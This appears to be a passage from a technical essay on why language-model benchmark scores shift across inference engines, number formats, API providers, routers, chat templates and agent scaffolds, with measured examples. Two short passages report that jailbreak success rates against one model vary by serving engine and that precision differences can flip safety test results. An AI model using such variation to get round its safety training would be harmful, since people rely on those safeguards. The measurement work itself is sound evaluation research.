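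Some kernels produce different outputs from run to run even when nothing else changes. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of a way to save memory in language models, reports a case on Nvidia's GH200 hardware in which a repeated run matched the first bit for bit at only 30 percent of positions. The cause was a single kernel in an Nvidia library. With that kernel switched off, repeated runs matched at every position, and the model ran no slower.

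Prefix caching also changes how a sum is grouped. The engine stores intermediate results for text it has processed so that a later request with the same opening can reuse them. Suppose it has stored results for 80 tokens, 48 new ones arrive, and the kernel works in blocks of 32. If the kernel processes the stored and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. Without the cache, it would add up the contributions of the same 128 tokens in exactly four blocks.

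Parallelism has a similar effect. A model too large for one graphics processor runs on several, which each compute part of a sum and then combine the parts. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four processors than with two. Engines also have their own kernels, which may round at different points. According to *The Silent Hyperparameter*, llama.cpp and Ollama add up products in FP32 even when the weights are in FP16.

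Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. Reordering a sum leaves the weights unchanged, but rounding them from 16 bits to 8 produces slightly different weights. In the emulation comparison, rounding the weights changes the program itself. Some engines also round the intermediate values to 8 bits as the model runs, using one scale for the whole batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the output depend on the batch. If one customer's text produces an unusually large value, the engine may round the other customers' numbers more coarsely.

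Differences in precision can affect safety behaviour. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that searches for prompts on which the same model gives different safety test results in two number formats. Averaged over four 7-billion-parameter models, the search succeeded in 84 percent of attempts for BF16 against FP16, and in 99.5 percent for 16-bit against 8-bit integers. Such prompts seem easy to find with a deliberate search. The figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary prompt would have the same effect, and the models, which include Llama 2, are old.

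### How far the scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in twelve setups. The setups varied in the type of Nvidia processor (two types), the number of processors (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). All used the vLLM engine with greedy decoding.

The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In BF16, the standard deviation across the twelve setups was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,200 tokens for answer length. The standard deviation of accuracy fell to 5.74 points in FP16 and to zero in FP32. But the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only 1.04 points, even though more than 90 percent of its answers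 diverged somewhere in the text, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

Random sampling doesn't remove the effect, but averaging over many runs shrinks it. With 16 sampled runs of the AIME problems, the reasoning model's average score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. With 64 runs, it was under 0.4. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend several sampled runs with error bars, or FP32 for a single greedy run.

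Larger models can be more consistent, at least on easier tests. Xin and colleagues tested two models on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K at three levels of load, changing nothing else on the server. The table compares the effects on the text, the final answers and the score.

| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
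|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.71, 93.93 and 94.01 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 | 16 | 94.69, 94.92 and 94.62 percent |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording of the output changed on 60 percent of the problems and the answer on 2.5 percent. The score moved by 0.3 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. This is acceptable for an evaluator who wants an average score, but less reassuring for someone testing whether a model will ever complete a dangerous task, since one changed answer could decide the result.

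### Five engines against a reference

These differences all arose within a single engine, whereas *The Silent Hyperparameter* compares different engines. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr ran five open-weight models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They used one Nvidia H100, FP16 weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time, and averaged the results over twelve random seeds. They prepared the prompts outside the engines so that no engine would apply its own template.

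The models took four tests: GSM8K, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. For each model and test, the table gives the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest scores among the six programs.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
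| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

DeepSeek had the largest gap, 16.6 points, scoring 78.47 percent on the reference and 61.87 percent on Ollama. The two programs gave different answers to more than 360 questions, or 27 percent. Half of the twenty gaps are under 3.3 points. Only three are above 6, and Ollama has the lowest score in all three. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a 4-point gap there is about eight questions.

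In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, the five models also ranked in the same order as on the reference. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek scored 35.86 percent and Qwen3 4B scored 35.35. On the reference, Qwen3 4B led by about 2.5 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the models were far apart in ability. Developers often compare new models with close rivals, where a shift of two or three points could change the order.

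#### Defaults that an evaluator can correct

Most of the largest gaps came from settings that engines apply automatically. Ollama added a special start-of-text token, even though Pape and colleagues had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Without the extra token, Llama's GSM8K score on Ollama rose by 8.34 points and DeepSeek's by 7.35. On LMDeploy, DeepSeek's score rose by 4.70 points to 78.24 percent, the same as its score on llama.cpp and SGLang.

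Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens that have already appeared. This probably hurts performance in mathematics because calculations have to repeat numbers. With the penalty off, DeepSeek's GSM8K score rose by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67. Pape and colleagues report the effect of each correction separately, and neither closes DeepSeek's gap on its own. Neither correction helped Qwen3 4B, because its template has no start token and removing the penalty didn't change its scores.

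These defaults violate the second premise, that a layer passes its inputs through unchanged. They don't show that the model lacks a correct output. On GSM8K, the three engines that didn't change DeepSeek's prompt scored within about a quarter of a point of the reference.

#### Drift with no consistent direction

Numerical differences remained after these corrections and were as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Turning off prefix caching raised DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp. Turning off CUDA graphs, a way to launch many kernels at once, moved GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points in either direction. Some individual answers changed even when the score stayed the same.

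One difference is that when two tokens have exactly the same score, the reference picks the one with the lower token ID, while LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel kernel happens to return. When Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy follow the reference's rule, DeepSeek's GPQA score fell by 3.54 points, so a higher benchmark score doesn't mean that an engine matches the reference more closely.

No engine was best across all models and tests. The reference had the best average rank, but that lead disappeared if GSM8K or Qwen3 Thinking 30B was left out. An evaluator who tried several engines and reported only the best result could inflate a score without changing the model. Pape and colleagues have no evidence that anyone has done this on purpose.

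#### The jailbreak result, and how far it reaches

*The Silent Hyperparameter* also tested two of the models on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The attack success rate for the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently; on vLLM, attacks against it succeeded 2 percent of the time, compared with 51.8 percent for DeepSeek.

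This is the study's most direct evidence about safety evaluations, but it comes from one small model with weak safeguards. Pape and colleagues looked for causes only on GSM8K and GPQA, so the 8.9 points could come from a stray start token, the repetition penalty or numerical drift. An evaluator could correct the first two by checking the engine's settings, but drift would be harder to remove.

The gaps between engines persisted across several changes of setup. They were slightly larger on a different Nvidia processor, the L40, where DeepSeek's GSM8K gap reached 17.2 points. They were about the same with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The study tested only models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and much larger models may be less sensitive to the choice of engine. It also did not simulate a busy commercial server.

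Readers of published scores often can't tell which engine produced them. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and hosting services in January 2026. They also used a language model to search papers from five leading conferences and found 9,018 that had run open-weight models. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36 percent named the engine.

### Which computation counts as correct

One could still keep the first premise by specifying the model as its weights together with a reference implementation. Exact arithmetic gives each token a single score, and higher precision brings different machines closer to that score. With FP32, the twelve setups in Yuan and colleagues' experiment agreed word for word on nearly 98 percent of MATH500 problems. All the setups can be seen as approximating the same calculation, some more closely than others.

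A reference also helps find mistakes. Nobody could call Ollama's score of 61.87 percent wrong without another score to compare it with. Once Pape and colleagues had the score from transformers, they looked for the cause of the difference and found an extra token. Engineers who speed up a model sometimes call their method "lossless", and *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* argues that in BF16 this claim needs a stated reference computation. Two of the paper's decoding methods, equal in exact arithmetic, produced the same text on only 20 of 32 problems.

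A reference implementation rounds too. In Pape and colleagues' tests, the transformers library ran in FP16, while llama.cpp kept its running sums in FP32 and so may have been closer to exact arithmetic in that step. Treating transformers as the reference is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't have the authority of a processor manual.

Few users would get the reference implementation's output, because it is slow. On the H100, the transformers library produced about 12 tokens per second with Qwen3 30B, against 137 for SGLang, and companies that serve many customers need the faster engines. An emulator is normally slower than the original machine, and when the two disagree, the engineer trusts the machine or its manual. With language models, by contrast, the deployed stack is often faster and less exact than the reference. The reference may be closer to the formulas, but people read the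 deployed stack's output.

Even the stack used to train a model doesn't determine one correct output, because it can include two programs that compute different probabilities for the same tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and a training program adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The model usually runs on a fast inference engine to generate the answers, while separate training software calculates how probable each token was. Xin and colleagues compared the two for Llama 3.1 8B over 100 training steps. With standard software, the two programs gave exactly the same probability for between 1.0 and 47.7 percent of tokens, depending on the step.

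These mismatches can seriously harm training, where each step builds on the last. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Xin and colleagues saw the average reward fall from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. When they made the engine and the trainer match bit for bit, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843.

The first premise therefore fails for individual outputs. A model served in 16-bit arithmetic has a range of legitimate outputs for the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, much as the x86 manual leaves some bits undefined after certain instructions. A weaker version of the premise holds for average scores. Two setups that differ only in rounding should give similar averages over enough questions and runs, so a large gap is a reason to look for a changed prompt or setting. Whether to correct such a change depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator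 should remove Ollama's penalty to measure the model itself, but leave it on to measure what Ollama's users get.

### Deterministic modes and what they cost

Engineers can remove much of the variation by forcing an engine to add in the same order every time. The property they want is batch invariance. Xin and colleagues define it with a function *F* that gives the output for a prompt *x* and a random seed *s*. In a slightly shortened form, an engine is batch-invariant if

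*F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*; *B*) = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*; *B*′)

for any *B* and *B*′. Here *M* is the model, *D* is the deployment, including the chips, the engine version and its fixed settings, and *B* is everything else happening on the server, such as other requests and cached text. Only *B* may change.

Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by writing kernels that keep the same order of addition for every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary version of vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) then announced a deterministic mode for SGLang based on the same work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports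 that this mode takes about 34 percent longer.

Deterministic inference can cause a much larger slowdown on a shared server. Gond and colleagues measured 845 tokens per second with ten requests running and 931 with eleven. If the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of larger models, vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced tokens per second by up to 74 percent.

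Several groups have since found methods that need less computation. Gond and colleagues let the engine generate text at full speed, then recompute it in batches of a fixed shape and go back wherever a token differs. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only the tokens whose top candidates have close scores, since a rounding error is unlikely to change the others. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size, so the ordinary fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. Padding works well when the server is full but wastes computation on filler when there are few requests.

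The fastest of these methods, Xin and colleagues' Detent, builds on the batch-invariance that many ordinary kernels already have. Outputs vary because the engine switches between kernels or changes their settings as the batch grows, so Detent fixes those few choices in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engines, while the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Its accuracy on GSM8K stayed within about half a point of SGLang's deterministic mode, a difference small enough to be chance.

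A "deterministic" mode may not be deterministic in every case. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by changing the batch, splitting up the prompt, reusing cached text, and reprocessing an answer the model had already written. Most configurations matched perfectly with Llama 3.1 8B, but all of them had mismatches in every category with Gemma 3 4B. Neither of vLLM's two configurations matched on any of the 90 comparisons with split prompts. Part of the cause was a kernel whose processing of every text in a batch depended on the longest one. Qin and colleagues also built an engine, called Vosti, with a computer-checked proof of determinism that rests on some assumptions about the compiler and the chip. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the standard engines.

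Deterministic output can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that returns zero for every score, which would be deterministic and useless. Ollama's extra start token would also pass a determinism test, because it is there every time. For an evaluator, a deterministic mode mainly makes a result repeatable, which helps with finding bugs and checking someone else's work. A single repeatable run can still be unlucky, so it doesn't replace averaging over many runs.

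The guarantee usually covers only one deployment. Zhao and colleagues exclude other hardware, kernel versions, number formats and ways of dividing the model between processors. Two evaluators with different chips could therefore each get a consistent answer that differs from the other's. Methods that work across machines need more computing resources or cover less of the model. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers then diverged between setups. Full FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, and LayerCast cuts that memory by 34 percent. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a faster method that gave identical bits on three generations of graphics processor, but only for a network's linear layers, which do most of its matrix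 multiplication.

A developer can also build determinism in from the start. DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. If a company served its customers with such kernels and published its settings, an evaluator with the same chips could rerun a customer's request and check the answer bit for bit. The evaluator would then have a single correct output to test against, but that output would depend on the deployment as well as the weights.

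## API providers, routers and agent scaffolds

A deterministic engine always gives the same output for the same prompt, but the prompt it receives may differ from the one the evaluator wrote, because other programs rewrite each request before it reaches the engine. They also process the answer on the way back. The second premise of the argument from emulation is that these programs pass inputs and outputs through unchanged.

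### One request through four layers

Suppose an evaluator wants to test how well Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, uses a search tool. Each request contains the conversation so far, a description of the tool, and settings such as a length limit. It may pass through a software development kit, a router, a provider's API and a chat template before reaching the model.

The software kit is a code library that packs the request into a format the provider accepts. Most providers accept Chat Completions, a format from OpenAI, so one kit can reach almost any model. But according to MiniMax (2025), another Chinese developer, the format has no way to send a model's earlier reasoning back to the model. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic supports only some of its features through this format. For OpenAI's own models from GPT-5.4 on, tool calls through Chat Completions work only with reasoning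 switched off, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them through this format at all.

A router, such as OpenRouter, gives customers access to many providers through one account and forwards each request to one of them. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b this way, the correct reasoning-effort setting never reached Amazon Bedrock, one of the providers. The model therefore performed the same at low, medium and high effort, and an evaluator who tested only one level would not have noticed the problem.

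The provider runs the model on its own servers under its own limits. It may cut off long answers or refuse requests when it is busy.

The chat template, a short script that comes with the model, then turns the request into a single text. It joins the messages and tool descriptions, with special markers to show whose turn it is. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how this step failed for Kimi K2. On a set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls, and the same model on the vLLM engine produced 218. An engineer traced the gap to three faults:

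- vLLM dropped the setting that makes the template add a marker to open the model's turn. Without the marker, the model often carried on the conversation in plain text and called no tool.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's raw code into the prompt.
- On the way back, vLLM's parser, which picks tool calls out of the model's text, discarded calls whose labels were not in exactly the right format.

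After repairs, about 1,000 calls were valid. In many of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's API prevents this with constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that fit an available tool. It also corrects badly formatted labels in the conversation before the model reads them. Its perfect record therefore comes from both the weights and this extra software. An evaluator who ran the weights alone would probably get a lower score, even without making any mistakes.

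### When a refused request counts as a zero

A layer can also stop a request entirely. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of tool request to small models on four engines. Ollama checks a flag in each model's template, and for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 it rejected the request before the model ran. llama.cpp accepted the request with the same weights, and the model produced a response. In its default configuration, vLLM rejected the request for both models they tried, while SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text.

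Ollama's refusal came with a clear error message, much as a processor traps an instruction it is not allowed to execute. The scaffold retried, gave up, and replaced this message with a generic error, which it saved in the transcript as if the model had written it. Anyone who later counted tool calls in the transcripts would have given Phi-3 0 percent, even though it had not been tested.

Models that Ollama accepted could also score too low. Tang and Zheng measured how often a model's turns contained a valid tool call, and found that no single interface was best for every model. When they added a plain description of the tools and the call format to the prompt, the rate rose from 23 to 82 percent for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and from 60 to 82 percent for Llama 3.2. But when they removed the official tools field and left only the description, Llama's rate fell to 44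 percent, because that model has built-in support for the field.

These percentages are rough because they come from only eight attempts per model. The smallest Qwen model scored 34 percent when each attempt was weighted equally and 85 percent when each turn was weighted equally, because one attempt went on for 41 turns of repeated valid calls. Constrained decoding made every local model produce valid calls in a single step, but in a full task the weaker models could no longer stop. One reached 869 turns before Tang and Zheng ended the run.

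### Epoch AI's comparison of providers

Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider matters for open-weight models. It ran gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and an earlier version of Kimi K2 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, changing only the provider, and averaged each score over four runs. Scores differed between providers for all five models, by amounts that depended on the model. The causes included:

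- **Rate limits:** Several providers refused requests because too many had arrived. This happened especially with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
- **Empty or shortened answers:** AtlasCloud, Mancer and, through OpenRouter, Fireworks sometimes returned incomplete answers that had not reached the length limit.
- **Token limits below those advertised:** SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut answers off early even though Epoch AI had asked for a higher limit.
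- **Timeouts and loops:** A few answers took longer than ten minutes, and a few repeated themselves until they hit the limit.

Epoch AI left out providers whose official limit was too low for the test. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of the test's questions.

In this comparison, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if it still failed. A provider with too few servers therefore got a lower score even if every answer it returned was as good as anyone else's. That is a fair measure for a customer who needs a reply, but it exaggerates differences in the model's ability. For its public benchmark results, Epoch AI normally keeps retrying until no errors remain.

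Some of the variation is also due to chance. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b's average on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74 to 80 percent across different prompts and temperatures, and Epoch AI saw a similar spread with no change in setup. Small gaps between providers on this test are therefore weak evidence against the second premise. The truncated answers and the missing reasoning setting are better evidence because Epoch AI could identify the fault directly.

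Providers had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the better-established Qwen3, and Epoch AI says that bugs at release often disappear over time. Independent evaluators want to publish scores soon after a release, when the layers are least reliable.

### Moonshot's tests of companies that serve Kimi K2

Developers of open-weight models have a reason to check other providers, since users may blame the model for a provider's mistakes. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from its own API. The first measure is whether the model calls a tool on the same requests. Let *P* be the share of the provider's tool calls that occur where Moonshot's API also made one, and *R* the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider matched. The score combines them:

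*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If each side calls a tool on 1,000 requests, and 800 of those requests are common to both, *P*, *R* and *F*₁ are all 80 percent. The second measure is the share of a provider's calls that have the required form.

Repeated runs on Moonshot's own API don't agree perfectly, because the model samples its tokens at random. In repeated runs of the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 (0905), the average *F*₁ was 84 percent and the lowest was 82.71 percent. Moonshot accepts any provider above 80 percent, so it tests for equivalence within a stated margin, which is based on the repeated runs of its own API. The table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025.

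| Kimi K2 0905 served by | Tool calls | Calls in valid form | Agreement on when to call (*F*₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100 percent | 84 percent on average with itself |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100 percent | Above 80 percent |
| vLLM, without a provider | 1,325 | 76.00 percent | Above 80 percent |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96 percent | Above 80 percent |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100 percent | 69.52 percent |
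| Nebius | 644 | 84.47 percent | 50.60 percent |

The two measures detect different problems. Together's service called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of the calls were malformed. Groq's calls were all well formed, but the model too often called a tool when Moonshot's API did not, or didn't call one when Moonshot's API did. Neither measure tests whether a call was sensible, so a provider could pass both and still do worse on a real task.

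A provider's result for one model didn't carry over to another. On the same day, DeepInfra's calls were all valid with Kimi K2 0905, but only 86.91 percent were valid with Kimi K2 Thinking.

Moonshot competes with these companies in selling access to Kimi K2, and its own service is the standard of comparison. It has published the test program and half of the test requests, so others can check the results. Much of the gap also seems fixable, since Moonshot advises providers to use recent versions of the engine, correct the labels of earlier tool calls, and add constrained decoding.

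Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, reports that a significant share of the strange benchmark scores users sent in came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning and checks that users send earlier reasoning back. The company also found widespread differences between its API and others, and extended its earlier tests into a longer set that includes images, long mathematical answers and agent tasks. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so a small evaluator could not easily repeat it for every provider.

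### Reasoning lost between turns

An agent's task can take dozens of turns. On each turn, the client adds the latest tool result to the conversation and sends it all back through the same layers. Anything a layer removes is missing from every later turn.

A layer can remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns. MiniMax tested its M2 model with this reasoning kept in the conversation and with it removed. M2 scored 87 with the reasoning and 64 without it on τ²-bench, a test of customer service with tools, and 44.0 against 31.4 on BrowseComp, a web search test. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the difference was only 2.2 points. One likely reason is that programming work is saved in files the model can reread, whereas a plan for a long search may exist only in the reasoning.

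Epoch AI attributes the 23-point gap to using MiniMax's own API instead of standard Chat Completions. But the gap comes from losing the reasoning, so a different API that preserved it might do just as well. OpenAI reports smaller gains from its newer Responses API, which can keep reasoning between turns: 3 percent on SWE-bench with the same prompt and setup, and 5 percent for GPT-5 on the original τ-bench. Each company was promoting its own interface, but MiniMax's results include tests where the benefit was small.

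Red Hat, a software company, examined a different layer in *How to prevent AI inference stack silent failures* (2026): the API server, called OGX, that its product places between the application and vLLM. Such a server can silently garble tool descriptions or drop parts of the conversation. Red Hat ran gpt-oss-120b with old and new versions of OGX and vLLM on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

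| | Old vLLM | New vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Old OGX | 44.8 percent | 46.0 percent |
| New OGX | 43.6 percent | 51.4 percent |

Upgrading vLLM alone raised the score by 1.2 points and upgrading OGX alone lowered it by 1.2, but upgrading both raised it by 6.6. The 1.2-point differences may be due to chance, and Red Hat has an interest in selling the two programs as a package. Still, the large combined gain suggests that an evaluator can't certify each layer on its own and assume that the layers will work together.

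### How much the scaffold changes a score

A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is designed to change a model's inputs. An emulator can at best match the original machine, but a good scaffold can raise a model's score well above what it would get with a plain one.

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. An earlier model, a version of DeepSeek R1, scored 33 percent with Epoch AI's tools in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), while DeepSeek reported 57.6 percent with a scaffold called Agentless. Some models in Brand and Denain's tests often failed to call the tools at all. They also note that developers tune their models to certain scaffolds, and that some scaffolds make several attempts at a problem and submit the best one.

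Weaker models can gain more from a change of scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 percent with Terminus-2 and 54.7 percent with Codex. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in the family, went from 37.4 to 52.1 percent. The gap between the two models was therefore 13 points with Terminus-2 and less than 3 points with Codex.

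Vats and Golev (2026) found a smaller effect in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

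#### Why the two findings differ

Vats and Golev deliberately removed some of the differences between the three scaffolds by giving them nearly the same system prompt, the same written advice on how to work and the same 15-minute limit. The scaffolds still differed in their tools, the files they load in advance and their rules for retrying. Published scores on SWE-bench Verified can also come from runs with different prompts, budgets and numbers of attempts. Epoch AI's figures are the largest differences for two models, so they show how large the effect of changing scaffolds can be, not its typical size.

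Fifty tasks, each worth 2 points, are also too few to rule out a bigger effect. The 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 18 points, which includes both of Epoch AI's figures.

A larger study, Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), largely reconciles the two. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning an unchanged setup typically changed the result of 13 percent of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13 percent, and switching the model changed 26 percent. On 445 easier tasks, with four of the models, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

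Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the 445 tasks, probably because of a length limit on single responses. When Claude Code hit its limit, it asked the model to continue. OpenCode did not, which ended 34 of its attempts, and 33 of those failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

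Most scaffold changes barely affect the success rate, but a few affect it a lot because one specific thing goes wrong or fits unusually well. A search for the largest difference will find those few. How a scaffold is connected to a benchmark can matter just as much. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one.

The 40-fold difference in token use may be overstated. By Vats and Golev's figures, Goose used about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and OpenCode about 26,000. Agents normally resend the whole conversation on every turn, and even mini-SWE-agent sends 800 tokens of fixed instructions and tool definitions each time. Goose's total may therefore leave out text that the other scaffolds count. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because Goose reports a total, but that does not establish what the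 total includes. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's token counts and found much smaller differences. The most expensive scaffold cost 1.03 to 4 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model.

### Why evaluators use wrappers anyway

A standard scaffold gives every model the same conditions. Epoch AI considers this good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out the most a model can do. If each model has its own scaffold, the developer who spends longest tuning to the benchmark may score highest. Commercial scaffolds also change often. Liu and Han cite one count in which popular scaffolds release more than two versions a day.

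Standard scaffolds change too, and they reflect design choices. Epoch AI's scaffold is a simple loop with a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade in February 2026 that raised scores significantly. Epoch AI then retested key models and removed the older scores from its default chart.

Identical conditions can also favour one developer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. Its organiser, ARC Prize, used a deliberately generic scaffold. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages, as OpenAI does in its own products, raised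 GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings open to all API users are fair, but scaffolds built for the benchmark are not. He said in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if evaluators report the settings and cost.

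ARC Prize now publishes two scores. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7 percent in the standard scaffold and 98.6 percent with OpenAI's own methods of managing the conversation. At low effort the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent. The standard score shows how models compare when each can keep only its own visible notes. Anyone who took it as a limit on what GPT-6 Astra can do in OpenAI's products would be badly wrong.

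Evaluators also use wrappers to save money, mainly on engineers' time. With a common kit or router, they don't have to write and maintain a separate connection to every provider. The runs may not be cheaper, though. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $17,332 with OpenAI's methods and $26,098 in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, partly because the model had to work things out again in the standard scaffold.

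An evaluator may want to keep test questions away from the model's developer, who could train on them. The developer's own API is the obvious reference for an open-weight model, but according to Epoch AI, it often has weaker data guarantees than other providers offer. With a closed model, the evaluator usually has fewer providers to choose from. ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to agree not to retain its questions, but still calls the set "semi-private" because some questions may leak over time. Using a router means that one more company handles the questions.

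Keeping a model's reasoning between turns can conflict with privacy, because the easiest way to keep it is to let the model's developer store the conversation. OpenAI's API can instead return the reasoning in encrypted form for the customer to send back on the next turn, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it in between. The customer's questions still pass through OpenAI's servers, and the method works only if every agent scaffold and router along the way passes on the encrypted text unchanged.

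## Sandboxes: time limits, memory and simulated surroundings

Even a layer that changes nothing in a request may be slow, or may leave an agent less memory than it would have in actual use. According to the third premise of the argument from emulation, the agent then takes longer but its score doesn't change. The premise holds for a question-and-answer test with no deadline, because an engine that produces 20 tokens per second uses the same weights and formulas as one that produces 200, and just finishes later. A limit on the length of the answer is enough to make the premise false, as in Verma's experiment.

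The premise can also hold under literal emulation. SWE-bench grades a software repair by running the program's own tests in a container, an environment with the files and programs the task needs. Epoch AI's containers hold x86 programs, so a Mac with an Arm chip has to run them through the emulator QEMU. In *SWE-bench-fast*, the developer greynewell (2026) ran the tests for 11 known correct repairs under QEMU and again in containers rebuilt for Arm. Emulation took 6.3 times as long (552 seconds against 87), and the two setups gave the same verdict on ten of the 11 repairs. The one mismatch occurred because the native container had a newer version of a code-formatting library. With the older version installed, all 11 verdicts matched. Both setups marked one of the correct repairs as a failure, so matching verdicts were not always correct.

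Those runs did not involve an agent. An agent installs packages, compiles programs and runs tests in a sandbox with limited memory and usually a time limit. If the sandbox is too slow or has too little memory, the attempt can end before the model has finished.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

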